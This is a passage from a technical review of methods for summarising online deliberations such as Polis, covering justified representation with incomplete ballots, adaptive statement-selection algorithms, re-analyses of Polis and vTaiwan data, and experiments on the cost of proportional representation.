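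Fair clustering is a reasonable replacement for k-means if the aim is a map that does not neglect large sets of similar people. It cannot replace justified representation (JR) for choosing statements, because it still measures how much people resemble each other. JR is hard to apply when votes are missing, because the convener cannot count how many people approve a given statement but none of those on the slate.

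## Guaranteeing representation when most votes are missing

Justified representation depends on which statements the same people support, not only on how many supporters each statement has. In the hundred-person example, X gets a place on the slate because its 20 supporters approve nothing else there. A platform can learn this only from people who have voted on both X and the statements on the slate.

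Halpern and colleagues studied how many votes this takes. In their model, a platform repeatedly picks a participant at random, shows that person t of the m statements, and records which ones the person approves. The platform can decide which statements to show together before anyone votes (a fixed, or non-adaptive, plan), or it can choose the next t statements based on the votes so far (an adaptive method). Fixed plans have some appeal because no participant can influence what others see and the platform can prepare everything in advance.

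### Why fixed plans fail

Suppose a slate has two places and only three statements have any supporters. Half the participants approve only P, and the other half approve both Q and R. JR requires P, because a slate of Q and R would leave half the participants without a statement they approve. But all three statements have 50% support, so P can't be identified unless at least one participant votes on two of them.

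If each person votes on two statements and the plan covers one in 18 of all possible pairs, the chance that the plan includes any pair from P, Q and R is at most 3/18, or 1/6. If it includes none of these pairs, the platform has to guess, and two statements picked at random from the three include P with probability 2/3. The plan therefore succeeds at most 5/6 of the time. Adding more statements with the same supporters as Q and R can make a lucky guess arbitrarily unlikely.

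The number of questions needed to cover a given share of all pairs grows with m². Halpern and colleagues prove that fixed plans cannot avoid this growth for any slate with two or more places, even if each question revealed how the whole population would vote on its t statements.

Longer slates can be harder still. With six places, seven statements can each have the support of a third of the participants, and every pair can have the joint support of a ninth, so the statements can be distinguished only by votes on three at once. The number of questions then grows with m³. A computer search for similar patterns raised the exponent to 11, but this result has little practical relevance because the formula in the proof requires a slate of about 7,300 statements to keep a fixed plan's chance of success below one half.

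The m² result matters more. If 2,000 participants each vote on 20 of 200 statements at random, about 19 people will vote on both statements in any given pair. With 2,000 statements, nobody will vote on both statements in about 83% of the pairs. An adaptive method could collect votes on every statement separately, identify P, Q and R as the only ones with supporters, and then show those three together.

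### The adaptive algorithm

Halpern and colleagues' algorithm improves a provisional slate by exchanging statements:

1. Start with any s statements.
2. Divide the remaining statements into batches of t − s, and show each batch, together with the whole slate, to a number of new participants.
3. Estimate the gain from each statement off the slate. A supporter who approves j statements on the slate contributes 1/(j + 1), everyone else contributes 0, and the gain is the average over all participants.
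4. Stop if the largest gain is below 1/s.
5. Otherwise, add the statement with the largest gain, remove the one whose loss lowers the PAV score least, and return to step 2.

Suppose there are 200 statements, the slate has five places, and each person casts 20 votes. Everyone votes on the five statements on the slate and 15 of the other 195, so covering all 195 takes 13 batches.

The stopping rule is the sufficient condition for EJR from the previous section, expressed as a share of participants. It also guarantees that in any group of (ℓ + 1) × n/s people who all approve the same ℓ statements, members approve an average of at least ℓ statements on the slate. EJR guarantees only that at least one member approves that many.

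The algorithm must eventually stop because every exchange raises the score. As in Aziz and Huang's proof, the losses from removing each statement add up to at most 1 per participant. A new statement with a gain of g accounts for g of that total, so at least one of the old statements can be removed with a loss of at most (1 − g)/s. If g is at least 1/s, the exchange raises the score by at least 1/s². The score cannot exceed H(s), so there can be at most s² × H(s) exchanges, or 57 for five places.

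This proof assumes exact gains. With estimated gains, the algorithm uses a slightly lower stopping threshold and shows each batch to enough people to make a serious error unlikely. The number of participants it needs grows slightly faster than m and does not depend on population size.

Accepting a weaker guarantee reduces the number further. Under α-EJR, a group needs ℓ/α × n/s members to claim ℓ places, where α is at most 1. With α = 0.75, the threshold for one place in the hundred-person example rises from 20 people to 27, so the X supporters lose their claim. The higher threshold lets the algorithm stop earlier and work with rougher estimates.

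The formal bounds are still far too large for a real conversation. For 200 statements, five places, 20 votes per person and a 5% risk of failure, the formula gives more than four billion participants for EJR and about 160 million for α = 0.75. These are worst-case bounds, so fewer people may be enough in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a conversation with 2,000 participants.

### Reusing earlier votes

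The basic algorithm discards all votes after each exchange and shows unpopular statements as often as promising ones. Halpern and colleagues' second version keeps the votes, prioritizes statements that could still bring a large gain, and makes an exchange as soon as there is enough evidence that it will raise the score.

Earlier participants may not have voted on every statement now on the slate, so the algorithm calculates the largest and smallest gain X could have. Suppose someone approves X, has voted on three of the five statements on the slate, and approves one of them. That person contributes 1/2 to X's gain if they would reject the two they haven't voted on, and 1/4 if they would approve both. The algorithm uses 1/2 for the largest possible gain and 1/4 for the smallest.

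### Tests on Polis and Reddit data

Halpern and colleagues tested the algorithms on 13 Polis conversations with 31 to 1,719 statements. They simulated between 87 and 1,000 participants per conversation, gave each 20 votes, and selected slates of five, seven and ten statements. They removed statements with more than 60% support, which would have made EJR too easy to satisfy. They also used much smaller sample sizes than those in the theorems.

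Each slate's score in the tests was 1/(s × largest remaining gain). A slate that scores above 1 is certain to meet EJR, while a score of 0.75 guarantees representation to groups a third larger than usual. The version that reuses votes scored at least 1 in 83% of the tests and at least 0.75 in all of them. The basic version often scored below 1. Picking the most popular statements scored below 1 in 38% of the tests, even with access to every vote.

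Choosing the most popular comments can leave some voters with few they approve of. Halpern and colleagues tested this on Reddit votes from a general politics forum and a conservative one, with 608 voters and 2,135 comments in total. About a quarter of the voters approved at most one of the ten most popular comments, while about 60% approved seven or more. When the adaptive algorithm chose the slate using exact information, fewer than 10% approved at most one. The version that reuses votes came close to this result with each person voting on 20 comments, less than 1% of the total.

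These results are encouraging, but the ballots were partly artificial. The researchers couldn't collect more votes from participants in finished conversations, so they filled in the missing votes with a model that relies on patterns shared by many participants. People with unusual combinations of views may therefore be harder to represent in practice than they were in these tests.

Participants may also cast fewer than twenty votes each. Halpern and colleagues report an average of 10.57 votes per person in the Uber conversation, though Moats and Tseng's totals work out to 27.

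### Checking a slate with incomplete ballots

*Approval-Based Committee Voting under Incomplete Information* (Imber, Israel and colleagues, 2021) examines what can be determined about a slate from the existing votes. Each participant has approved some statements, disapproved others and not voted on the rest. A slate *possibly* satisfies justified representation (JR) if at least one way of filling in the missing votes would make it do so, and *necessarily* satisfies JR if every way would.

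Trying every combination of missing votes is impossible in a large conversation, but checking the best and worst cases is enough. In the best case, everyone approves the statements on the slate that they haven't voted on, and no statement off the slate gains any supporters. In the worst case, everyone rejects the statements on the slate that they haven't voted on and approves all the others they haven't voted on.

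The pet conversation from the first section has six participants, so a group needs three people to claim a place on a slate of two. If the slate contains the statements about dogs and cats, only Farid has approved neither. One person is too few to claim a place, so the slate satisfies JR.

If the slate contains the statements about cats and rabbits, Ana, Ben and Carla have approved neither, and all three approve the one about dogs. Ana and Ben haven't voted on the rabbit statement, and Carla hasn't voted on the cat one. In the worst case, none of them approves the statement they haven't voted on, and the slate fails JR. But if any of them does, at most two of the three are left without a statement they approve, which is too few to violate JR, so the slate possibly satisfies it. The convener can ask for these three missing votes to find out.

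These tests do little to distinguish between slates when most votes are missing. If everyone has voted on a random tenth of the statements, 59% of participants have voted on none of the statements in a slate of five, and only about one in 100,000 has voted on all five. Almost every slate then possibly satisfies JR, and almost none necessarily does.

A convener can ask everyone to vote on the five chosen statements. If more than four-fifths of the participants approve at least one, the slate satisfies JR regardless of the other missing votes, because the remaining participants are too few to be entitled to a statement of their own.

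### Reaching as many people as possible

In *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025) try to maximise coverage, the share of participants who approve at least one statement on the slate. This can help minorities, but it doesn't guarantee a small group a statement on the slate if another statement would cover more people.

With complete votes, the simple procedure that always finds a slate satisfying JR also achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. No fast method can guarantee a higher share unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

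Lindeboom and colleagues adapt this procedure to missing votes by showing random participants the slate so far together with a batch of other statements. They use the responses to add the statement that seems to reach the most new people. As with JR, the number of votes needed grows with m² for fixed plans, but they calculate that it grows only slightly faster than linearly for their adaptive method.

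But their figures for the adaptive method need correcting. For 1,000 statements, eight places and batches of 20, they report that 432,920 votes are enough to guarantee 85% of the 63% with a 5% risk of failure, while their formula gives about 4.3 million.

The theorem also assumes only that at least s people approve something, which is too weak. Suppose eight people in a million each approve a different statement and nobody else approves any. If the platform shows each statement to a few hundred people at a time, it will probably find none of the eight. The proof goes wrong because it measures coverage as a number of people in one step and as a share of participants in another. A guarantee that doesn't depend on population size is possible only if the best slate covers a sizeable share of the population, and even then it takes more votes than the formula gives.

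The experiments do not depend on this theorem. Lindeboom and colleagues used 18 Polis conversations, again with artificially completed ballots, and 100 simulated elections. With complete votes and eight places, their methods covered about 80% of participants on average. With about 20 votes per person, they achieved 85–95% of that coverage.

If eight selected statements cover 80% of participants, the remaining fifth approve none of them. JR is violated if that fifth includes a group, at least an eighth of all participants, who all approve the same unselected statement, so a convener would still have to check for such a group.

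On the Polis data, the better of their two methods covered 8.6% more people than an approximate version of PAV and 6.3% more than picking the most popular statements. PAV thus covered slightly fewer people on average than picking by popularity. PAV deliberately gives large groups several places, so lower coverage does not make it a worse method, but the result shows that proportional representation and broad coverage can conflict.

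Lindeboom and colleagues also consider mistaken votes. When they reversed each vote with a probability of 10%, coverage fell by only 3–5% with complete ballots. When each person also cast only about 20 votes, coverage fell to 70–80% of its level with complete and accurate votes. Their theoretical remedy is to repeat each question and take the majority answer. In the Uber conversation, this would mean asking every question 32 times. The remedy also assumes that mistakes are independent, but someone who misreads a statement once will probably misread it again.

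### Using these methods on a live platform

Both adaptive methods estimate how many people support a statement and how well the slate already represents them, much as a poll estimates support from a sample. They don't have to guess how any individual would have voted. Missing votes make the estimates less precise, but they don't make an inactive participant look like a moderate, as they can on Polis's map.

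This guarantee requires the platform to control who votes on what. K-means can group participants using whatever votes arrive, but the adaptive algorithms need people to vote on the slate and the alternatives together, and those votes can't be collected from an old conversation. Polis already uses earlier votes to choose which statements to show people, but it doesn't test whether a slate leaves people out. Halpern and colleagues suggest that a platform could combine the two methods, either by using each to choose some of the statements a person sees or by dividing the participants between them.

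Grossi lists three reasons why votes are missing on live platforms: people come and go, new statements keep arriving, and eventually there are too many statements for anyone to consider. The theorems address only the last.

They assume that each new participant is a random draw from the same population. On a real platform, a taxi drivers' association might share the link on Monday and Uber might email its customers on Thursday. A statement's estimated gain could then change because different people were voting. Reusing old votes would mix the two populations, while discarding them would make the slate depend on who arrived last.

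The model also assumes that everyone answers all t questions. Many Polis participants leave too early to vote on even a slate of seven, let alone the alternatives. If people who leave early have different views, the slate will represent those who stay.

Late statements are easier to deal with. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover statements with too few votes, and they suggest a deadline for submissions, which some Polis conversations have used. A deadline gives later statements a fair chance of getting votes, but it prevents people who arrive afterwards from raising new points.

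An organised group could also manipulate adaptive routing. The version that reuses votes shows a statement less often once its possible gain looks small, so the group could arrive early and vote a rival statement down before that statement's supporters see it. The basic version is less vulnerable because it shows every statement not on the slate to the same number of new people in each round, but it needs more votes to find a good slate.

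## What recomputing deployed conversations shows

Anyone who has the votes from a finished conversation can cluster them again, but can't go back and collect the votes that an adaptive algorithm would have prompted. If a Polis convener publishes a report, other people can usually download the anonymised votes behind it. Gelauff has made the broadest use of these files, with conversations that ran between 2017 and 2025.

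### The collection

Polis conversations have no public index, partly because conveners can run the software on their own servers. Gelauff searched the web and digital archives for mentions of Polis and for pages that looked like Polis conversations, and found 329 sets of exported files. He removed 56 duplicates, two demonstrations and a conversation with only seven votes, and added one that its convener had published as a spreadsheet. This left 271 conversations with 8.6 million votes.

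He analysed 119 of them in detail. Of the others, 94 had fewer than 100 voters and 50 had no single clear voting period. He doubted the integrity of the votes in two more and set aside another six.

| | Participants | Statements | Votes | Length in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 332 | 128 | 10,449 | 11.1 |
| Middle half | 176–552 | 73–262 | 4,874–25,172 | 5.6–18.2 |
| Largest | 33,421 | 7,378 | 2,013,990 | 51.9 |

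Gelauff does not report sparsity, but a conversation with the median number of participants, statements and votes would have a vote matrix about 75% empty. This is a rough estimate because the three medians come from different conversations. Larger conversations tend to have emptier matrices because people vote only slightly more when there are more statements. In Gelauff's data, 10% more statements go with about 2% more votes per participant. At that rate, a conversation with twice as many statements would get 14% more votes per participant, and the filled share of its matrix would be 43% lower.

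These are the conversations one researcher could find, so they are not a random sample. One Slovak organisation, DEMDIS, ran 22 of the 119. Aufstehen, a German left-wing movement that asked its early supporters in 2018 what it should stand for, accounts for 31% of the votes. The analysis also leaves out conversations with fewer than 100 voters, where the groups are probably least stable. Gelauff used AI tools to help write the analysis scripts and says he checked all the results himself. He plans to release the dataset when the paper is formally published, and until then nobody else can easily repeat the whole analysis.

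### Clustering the final votes afresh

Gelauff reclustered the final votes of each conversation with Polis's own settings, including its limits on K, but without the warm start. Earlier rounds therefore could not affect the new clusters.

| | Two groups | Three groups | Four groups | Five groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Polis | 85 (74.6%) | 20 (17.5%) | 6 (5.3%) | 3 (2.6%) | 114 |
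| Recomputed | 70 (62.5%) | 15 (13.4%) | 15 (13.4%) | 12 (10.7%) | 112 |

Both numbers are available for 112 conversations. In 70 of these the number of groups stayed the same, in 33 it rose and in nine it fell.

Gelauff does not break the changes down by the number of groups Polis had reported, but the totals show how many conversations at most or at least could have kept their number. After recomputation, 70 conversations have two groups, and Polis had reported more than two for at most nine of them. Therefore at least 61 of the roughly 85 conversations with two reported groups still have two, which is at least seven in ten. Only 70 conversations kept their number at all, so at most nine of those with three, four or five reported groups did. There were at least 27 of these, so at most one in three kept its number.

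The groups can change even when their number, K, stays the same. For example, both calculations could divide a hundred people into two groups of fifty, with each new group taking half its members from each old one. Knowing someone's old group would then not help predict their new one. A better comparison would check, for every pair of participants, whether the two calculations agree on putting them in the same group. Gelauff reports no such figure, but says that he could not recover the reported groups "in any meaningful way".

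That failure also makes it harder to say why K changed. Gelauff describes the missing warm start as the only difference between the two calculations, but he would need the reported groups to check that he had reproduced the rest of the procedure exactly, and he could not obtain them. He also found several bugs in the code, and the software changed during the years these conversations took place. The missing warm start probably explains many of the 42 changes, but perhaps not all of them.

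The way Polis delays changes in K may explain why most of the changes found by recomputing were increases. A conversation with very few participants can have only two groups, so most conversations start with two. Polis switches to another K only after it scores best four times in a row. If the best value keeps alternating between three and four, neither reaches four in a row and the map continues to show two groups. A fresh calculation has no earlier K to keep, so it can switch immediately. Gelauff doesn't test this explanation.

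He also does not claim that the recomputed numbers are more correct. We have no independent record of how many groups these participants formed, and the new calculation still uses imputed votes, two axes and a minimum of two groups. For the same reasons, the large share of conversations with two groups is weak evidence of how often publics divide in two. As shown earlier, this procedure also finds two groups in an evenly spread crowd.

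### Why repeated runs agree with each other

Gelauff also tested how much the groups depend on chance. The first round of PCA begins from a random starting point, so he ran the calculation from six different starting points for each of 180 conversations. The results were byte-for-byte identical in 97.8% of cases.

This is consistent with his failure to reproduce the exported groups. The six runs used the same votes and differed only in the random starting point, which soon stops affecting the PCA. The published groups also depend on the earlier rounds, which the export does not record.

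Suppose a map shows two groups, and a late burst of votes makes three groups the best choice. If Polis recalculates only three more times before the convener downloads the data, it still reports two. Someone who clusters the final votes from scratch will get three groups from every random starting point, so all six runs would agree with each other but not with the report.

The timing of the convener's decisions has a similar effect. A rejected statement still influences the groups until the next calculation, and the centres from the earlier round may carry that influence into later ones. The export shows which statements the convener rejected but not when.

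A fresh clustering of the final votes is therefore easier to check than the official one. If a convener publishes it with the code and settings, other people can reproduce it. It may still describe the participants poorly, but anyone who reproduces it can find out why.

The people who rewrite the software have run into related problems. Polis Community found in March 2025 that Red Dwarf had not been loading the last participant's votes, which left most of its PCA results slightly off. The Polis developers are replacing the original engine, written in Clojure, with a Python version. *Deep analysis of Python-Clojure discrepancies and fix plan*, a set of notes in the project's code archive, reports that the two versions produce slightly different output. Among other differences, the Python version had no delay before changing K. The developers consider the Python version correct when it matches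 the old engine. The notes were partly machine-written, and the change history mentions inaccuracies that the developers fixed after checking the notes claim by claim.

According to the same notes, the old engine switches to a form of PCA that processes the data in small batches for very large conversations, with cutoffs at 10,000 participants and 5,000 statements. Aufstehen's conversation was well above the participant cutoff, but it was too large for Gelauff to recompute, so his results do not show how stable the groups are at that size.

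### Re-analyses of the Uber votes

The votes from Taiwan's Uber consultation are public, and several people have analysed them again. They do not even start from the same numbers.

| Source | Participants | Participants kept for grouping | Statements | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polis report | 4,844 | 1,275 | 197 | 51,258 |
| Student re-analysis | 1,921 | 1,296 or 1,269 | 196 | not given |
| Moats and Tseng | 1,737 | not given | 196 | 47,539 |
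| Small and colleagues | close to 2,000 | 1,238 | 98 after moderation | not given |

The first row comes from *Independent Research (2022)*, a student project page that quotes the Polis report. Its total of 4,844 participants probably includes people who opened the conversation without voting. That total also seems to explain the low average of 10.57 votes per person that Halpern and colleagues gave for this conversation, since 51,258 votes divided by 4,844 people is 10.58. The number of people in the groups varies much less between sources, by about 5%, because the seven-vote minimum removes most of the people whom the sources count differently.

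In the student re-analysis, *How Consensus can be Involved through Innovating Voting Mechanism*, Chuang and Zhou (2022) kept participants with at least seven votes, removed rejected statements and ran a standard version of PCA. Two axes captured about 30% of the variation, close to the 28% in the developers' analysis, so this part of the result does not seem to depend on the software.

The map changed much more when they switched from PCA to UMAP, which they preferred because it showed the differences between groups more clearly. They decided from the UMAP plot that there were two groups, then ran k-means with K set to two, so their analysis can't confirm that the Uber conversation had two groups. It is also a weak source because it gives two different counts of the participants who passed the filter, and dates for the statements that don't match the records of the consultation.

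A clear gap on a UMAP plot may have little to do with opinions. In *UMAP of the data for and against*, the blogger nishio plotted 5,000 rows with 100 columns, in which 3% of the cells were +1, 3% were −1 and the rest were zero. The plot showed clusters that seemed to make sense. Many of them had rows with only one nonzero value at their core. Such rows are identical when they have the same value in the same column, so an algorithm that looks for dense areas finds many.

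Nishio's data look random. If 6% of the cells were filled at random, about 76 of 5,000 rows would have at most one value, and Nishio's data had 80 such rows. Yet a few dozen nearly empty rows were enough to make the plot look meaningful. Polis's seven-vote minimum would exclude participants with so few votes from the groups, so the example is mainly a warning for analysts who replace PCA and k-means and also drop that minimum.

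### What conveners put in and take out

Clustering can only use statements that participants had a chance to vote on, and conveners have a lot of control over which statements those are. Conveners open a conversation with a median of 23 statements. These opening statements make up 17.6% of the final total in the median conversation, and 77% in one conversation.

The convener's opening statements divide people more than the participants' own. Among statements with at least seven votes, a majority agreed with 70.1% of the opening statements and 84.2% of the participants' statements. Disagree votes made up 29.4% of the votes on opening statements and 17.0% of those on participants' statements. If we ignore passes, votes on a statement with 29.4% disagreement vary about 1.5 times as much as votes on one with 17.0%. PCA finds the directions in which votes vary most, and opening statements are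 also available to everyone from the first day, so fewer of their cells are empty. They probably have considerably more influence on the map than the same number of participants' statements. Gelauff does not recompute the groups without them, which would be necessary to measure this influence.

In 61% of the conversations the convener also added statements later, with a median of nine. Some of these seem to be corrections. Polis does not let conveners edit a statement, so fixing a typo means rejecting the original and submitting a new version. Gelauff found that 9.8% of these later additions closely resembled a statement a participant had already written, whereas only 0.2% resembled one written afterwards. Replacing a statement this way loses votes, because the calculation ignores those on the original and people who have already left cannot vote on the replacement.

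Conveners rejected more than 16,000 of the 37,000 statements that participants submitted. More than half of all submissions never received a vote from anyone but their author. Some rejected statements had already collected votes, about 181,000 in total. About 11% of these votes are automatic agree votes by the statements' authors, and the rest come from participants whose answers no longer count towards the groups.

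Gelauff compared 1,212 statements that conveners had rejected, each with at least ten votes, with other statements from the same conversations. Agreement was 9.3 percentage points lower for the rejected statements, mostly because passes were 6.7 points higher. Disagreement was not significantly higher. This is consistent with conveners removing unclear or irrelevant statements rather than controversial ones. But the comparison covers only a small part of the rejected statements. It leaves out those that conveners blocked before anyone could vote, where they would have the most freedom to remove opinions they disliked.

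The automatic agree votes are probably a smaller problem for the groups. Only 15.8% of participants wrote anything, and someone who has voted on thirty statements will not move far because of one wrong vote. Gelauff's estimate that 18.5% of these votes are wrong is also uncertain. On average, his method's predictions for authors' votes on their own statements were only 0.078 more favourable than for the next statement they saw. If the method worked well and most authors supported what they wrote, the difference should be bigger. So either many people submit statements they don't particularly support, or the method often fails to detect support.

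### Two kinds of conversation

How many votes are missing depends heavily on how many statements the convener approves. Gelauff classifies 48 conversations as exhaustible, meaning people can finish them, and 64 as open-ended. The median participant answered 93% of the available statements in exhaustible conversations and 15% in open-ended ones.

People worked about equally hard in exhaustible and open-ended conversations. The median first session lasted 226 seconds in both, with 33 votes in exhaustible conversations and 27 in open-ended ones. The number of statements differed more, with a median of 85 in exhaustible conversations and 208 in open-ended ones. Participants may try harder to finish when they can see the end, but Gelauff cautions that he cannot show this from observational data. The completion rates are also estimates, and for 4% of participants in exhaustible conversations, he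 counted more votes than statements he thought were available.

Imputation fills a small part of a typical participant's row in an exhaustible conversation but most of it in an open-ended one, so the groups in an exhaustible conversation mostly reflect votes that people cast. If missing votes create spurious groups, recomputation should change K more often in open-ended conversations. Gelauff's data could be used to test this, but he does not report the changes in K separately for the two types of conversation.

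A convener can get a fuller matrix by keeping the list short and letting in fewer new ideas, but then the convener has chosen most of what people can respond to.

### The routing bug

From March 2025 to July 2026, the routing bug gave every statement the same chance of being shown to participants. Polis therefore stopped favouring statements that are new, help place people on the map or are likely to foster consensus, which the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* lists as the aims of routing.

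New statements were affected most. Suppose a participant adds one to a conversation with 100 older statements, each with twenty evenly divided votes. Under the intended formula, the new statement has roughly ten times the priority of each older one, so it has about a 9% chance of being shown next. With equal odds, it has a 1% chance, and many people in an open-ended conversation, where the median participant casts 27 votes in the first session, would leave without seeing it.

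However, the bug may have improved the groups. Imputation and the rescaling of positions assume that votes are missing at random, and equal odds bring the data closer to that. A conversation from this period may have a more accurate map than an otherwise identical one from 2024, although its newest statements have fewer votes.

Gelauff suggests treating the bug as a natural experiment. Most statements in his collection got more agree than disagree votes, and he cannot tell whether this is because participants write agreeable statements or because Polis's routing shows such statements more often. If routing is the cause, the pattern should be weaker in votes cast while the bug was active. Nobody has made this comparison yet. The dates alone are not enough, because conveners with their own servers may have been running an older or newer version of the code.

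### Five groups from 104 voters

These findings affect how to read a single report, such as the one from a vTaiwan consultation on AI. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes how vTaiwan and the Taiwan Network Information Center asked in December 2024 what Taiwan should consider when regulating AI. By 17 December, 104 people had voted, and Polis reported five opinion groups.

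Polis's limit on K allows five groups in a conversation of this size. Five is also the most it can ever report, and only three of the 114 conversations in Gelauff's table had that many. The silhouette coefficient might have been highest at six or seven groups. Recomputing the conversation might also give only two, since at most a third of the reports with three or more groups kept their number when Gelauff recomputed them.

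The groups must also be small. Yang and Bachmann do not give their sizes, but 104 people split into five groups would average about 21 each. If a quarter of them cast fewer than seven votes, as in Gelauff's collection, about 78 remain, or 16 per group. Suppose twelve members of such a group agree with a statement and four disagree. Even if the sixteen were a random sample of a larger camp, support in that camp could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 90%. They were volunteers, so the real uncertainty is greater. If one of the four had agreed instead, the statement's group-aware consensus score would be almost 8% higher, enough to change the order of statements with similar scores.

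vTaiwan collected no demographic data, so nobody can check whether the groups differ in age, occupation or anything else besides their votes. "Taiwan has five camps on AI" is therefore not a conclusion this report can support. A safer reading is that 104 volunteers disagreed in more than one way, and that the software divided them into five.

The organisers then used ChatGPT to interpret the statements that stood out in each group, and the result became a decision tree showing how the groups diverged. This adds another layer of interpretation between the votes and the reader. A tree suggests that people split over one issue and then the next, but k-means groups them by their overall position on the map, without any such sequence. If the five groups are unstable, a fluent description of each makes that harder to notice.

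But the organisers used the tree mainly to explain why they had picked five divisive statements for a workshop in Taipei on 20 December, and that use can tolerate errors in the groups. The 44 people who came voted on each statement again, before and after discussing it, so their answers did not depend on anyone's place on the Polis map. A bad grouping might have led them to spend part of the afternoon on the wrong topics.

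The workshop also gives some reason to doubt that positions on this subject were fixed. After the discussion, 53.1% of participants changed their answer on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and 30.0% changed theirs on whether to leave AI's effects on industry to the market. The attendees were self-selected and some had not voted online, so they can't be treated as representative of the 104 people who had. Still, camps are supposed to differ in a lasting way, and opinions that change within a single session are a poor basis for identifying them.

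vTaiwan has published the votes, so these doubts can be checked. An analyst could cluster them afresh with K from two to five, publish the silhouette coefficient for each, and repeat the calculation many times with a random tenth of the participants left out. If the same people kept ending up together, the five groups would deserve more confidence. If membership changed every time, it would be better to report the divisive statements and leave out the groups.

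Yang and Bachmann's other case avoids the problem because they divided people into discussion groups without claiming that the groups were camps. In 2024, a committee of 37 residents met in Winterthur, Switzerland, to distribute public money for culture, and the organisers needed six discussion groups of similar size. Yang and Bachmann placed the members on a PCA map according to their earlier votes on more than fifty projects, then cut the map into six slices like a pizza, adjusting the angles until each slice held six or seven people. The committee discussed the projects first in these groups and then in mixed ones.

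Afterwards, 83% said it had been easy to reach a decision among people who voted like them, compared with 65% for the mixed groups. The first figure may be higher partly because the like-minded groups always met first, which left the second round to deal with the remaining disagreement. The slices still did what the organisers needed, and there were six of them because of the seating plan.

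## Experiments that compare ways of choosing statements

Few researchers have tested whether a summary that relies on opinion groups serves participants better than one that ignores them. Clustering old votes again can't test this, because it shows only how stable the groups are. Grossi wrote in May 2026 that there was virtually no research on which algorithms deliberation platforms should use. Gelauff calls comparisons of digital methods rare, and his examples compare whole platforms, such as Polis and Decidim in a student assembly. Those two differ in almost everything participants see and do, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of clustering.

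A randomised trial and two analyses of votes from Remesh come closer.

### A randomised trial of three summaries

*The Efficacy of Different Analysis Algorithms for Summarizing Online Deliberations* (Venkat, 2024) compared three ways of reducing a conversation to a short list of statements for policymakers. The first was Polis's own clustering summary. The second came from computational social choice, the field that produced JR, and is meant to portray every perspective. The third used abstract argumentation theory, which treats a debate as a network of statements that attack each other. It looks for sets of statements that don't attack each other, so that those listed for one perspective are consistent. The joint recommendations on Uber in Taiwan seem to have lacked this consistency.

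Participants from a nationally representative sample judged how well the summaries represented their concerns. The social-choice summary consistently did better than Polis's. Venkat's abstract contains neither the size of the difference nor a claim that the argumentation summary also consistently did better than Polis's.

This seems to be the only randomised comparison between Polis's clustering and a rule from voting theory. Venkat reported it in a Master of Engineering thesis at MIT, and no replication seems to have appeared. Venkat also concludes that the social-choice algorithm needs more theoretical work before it fully suits real platforms.

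One plausible reason for the result is that Polis chooses statements for each group that distinguish it from the others. A statement with 60% support in a group and 10% elsewhere is more distinctive than one with 95% support in the group and 90% elsewhere, yet four in ten members of the group don't support it. Those members may find only other people's views in the summary. A rule based on JR instead ensures that no sizeable set of people who support the same statement is left without a chosen statement they approve.

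Alternatively, participants may have found the Polis summary harder to read or disliked seeing people sorted into groups. Ratings of whole summaries aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

An average rating can also rise while a minority feels worse represented. If 90% of participants rate their representation half a point higher and 10% rate it two points lower, the average rises by a quarter of a point. People may also judge representation by different standards. *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) found that different groups of respondents gave different weight to particular characteristics, though it studied panels of people rather than lists of statements.

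Another difficulty is that a rating scale can show little difference between methods when almost everyone is satisfied. *Generative Social Choice* reports a trial on abortion policy in which the slate designed for balanced JR did at least as well as a baseline slate at every rating level. But the baseline already averaged 5.15 out of 6, and only three people given a baseline statement rated it below the midpoint, compared with one for the balanced JR slate.

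### What justified representation costs

A platform that imposes JR may have to drop statements that score well on something else, such as popularity. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, measure this loss as a ratio:

price of JR = (highest total score of any slate) / (highest total score of any slate that satisfies JR)

In the hundred-person example, the A and B statements have 40 supporters each and X has 20, so the most popular slate of five gets 200 approvals. A slate that satisfies JR must include X and can get at most 180. The price of JR is therefore 200/180, or about 1.11.

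The price can be much higher when the score is max-min agreement, the lowest approval rate in any group. Revel and colleagues prove that it can then be as high as the number of places on the slate. In a scaled-up version of one of their examples, 1,200 people form two groups of 600, and the slate has three places. Two statements are each popular in one group and have no support in the other. The same 100 people in each group support three other statements. Max-min agreement is 0 for the popular statements and 1/6 for the other three, so those three fill the slate and 1,000 people approve nothing on it. Polis's group-aware consensus would select the same three statements.

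The price of JR stays low if participants fall into a few groups and each group has a statement that all its members approve. With g such groups, choosing one of these statements for each group satisfies JR, and the remaining s − g places can go to the statements with the highest scores. The price is then at most s/(s − g), or 1.33 for eight places and two groups. If Polis's opinion groups met this condition, choosing by cluster and choosing by shared approval would hardly conflict.

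Real groups are less uniform. Revel and colleagues simulated two opposed groups and found that the price was close to 1 when members of each group largely agreed. It rose as opinions within the groups became more varied, then fell once opinions varied so much that large cohesive groups were unlikely.

The researchers also used real comments from two Remesh sessions in the summer of 2024, in which about 300 Americans each discussed campus protests and the right to assemble. For each of ten questions, they selected eight statements from between 103 and 310, so a cohesive group needed an eighth of the participants to claim a place. They ranked the statements by total approvals, by max-min agreement across left-, centre- and right-leaning participants, and by scores from Google's Perspective API, a set of classifiers that score only the text, here for qualities such as respect and reasoning.

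To impose JR, the researchers filled places on the slate using the simple procedure described earlier until no group could still claim one, then filled the remaining places by score. A participant is unrepresented here if they approve none of the eight statements.

| Score | Unrepresented without JR | Unrepresented with JR | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 18% | 5% | 1.05 |
| Max-min agreement | 15% | 4% | 1.06 |
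| Text classifier | 5% | 2% | 1.12 |

The classifier's figures in this table are averages of the paper's results for the ten questions. The paper's main text gives 4% and 1.18, which don't match those results.

A price of 1.05 means the new slate keeps about 95% of the approvals. The prices were low because, on every question, one or two statements were enough to satisfy JR, which left at least six places for high-scoring statements.

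The prices overstate the loss that JR itself causes. The classifier's slates already satisfied JR on all ten questions, so requiring JR would not have lowered their scores, and the price of 1.12 comes entirely from the procedure used to impose it. If we set the price to 1 wherever the original slate satisfied JR, the average prices for total approvals and max-min agreement fall to about 1.03.

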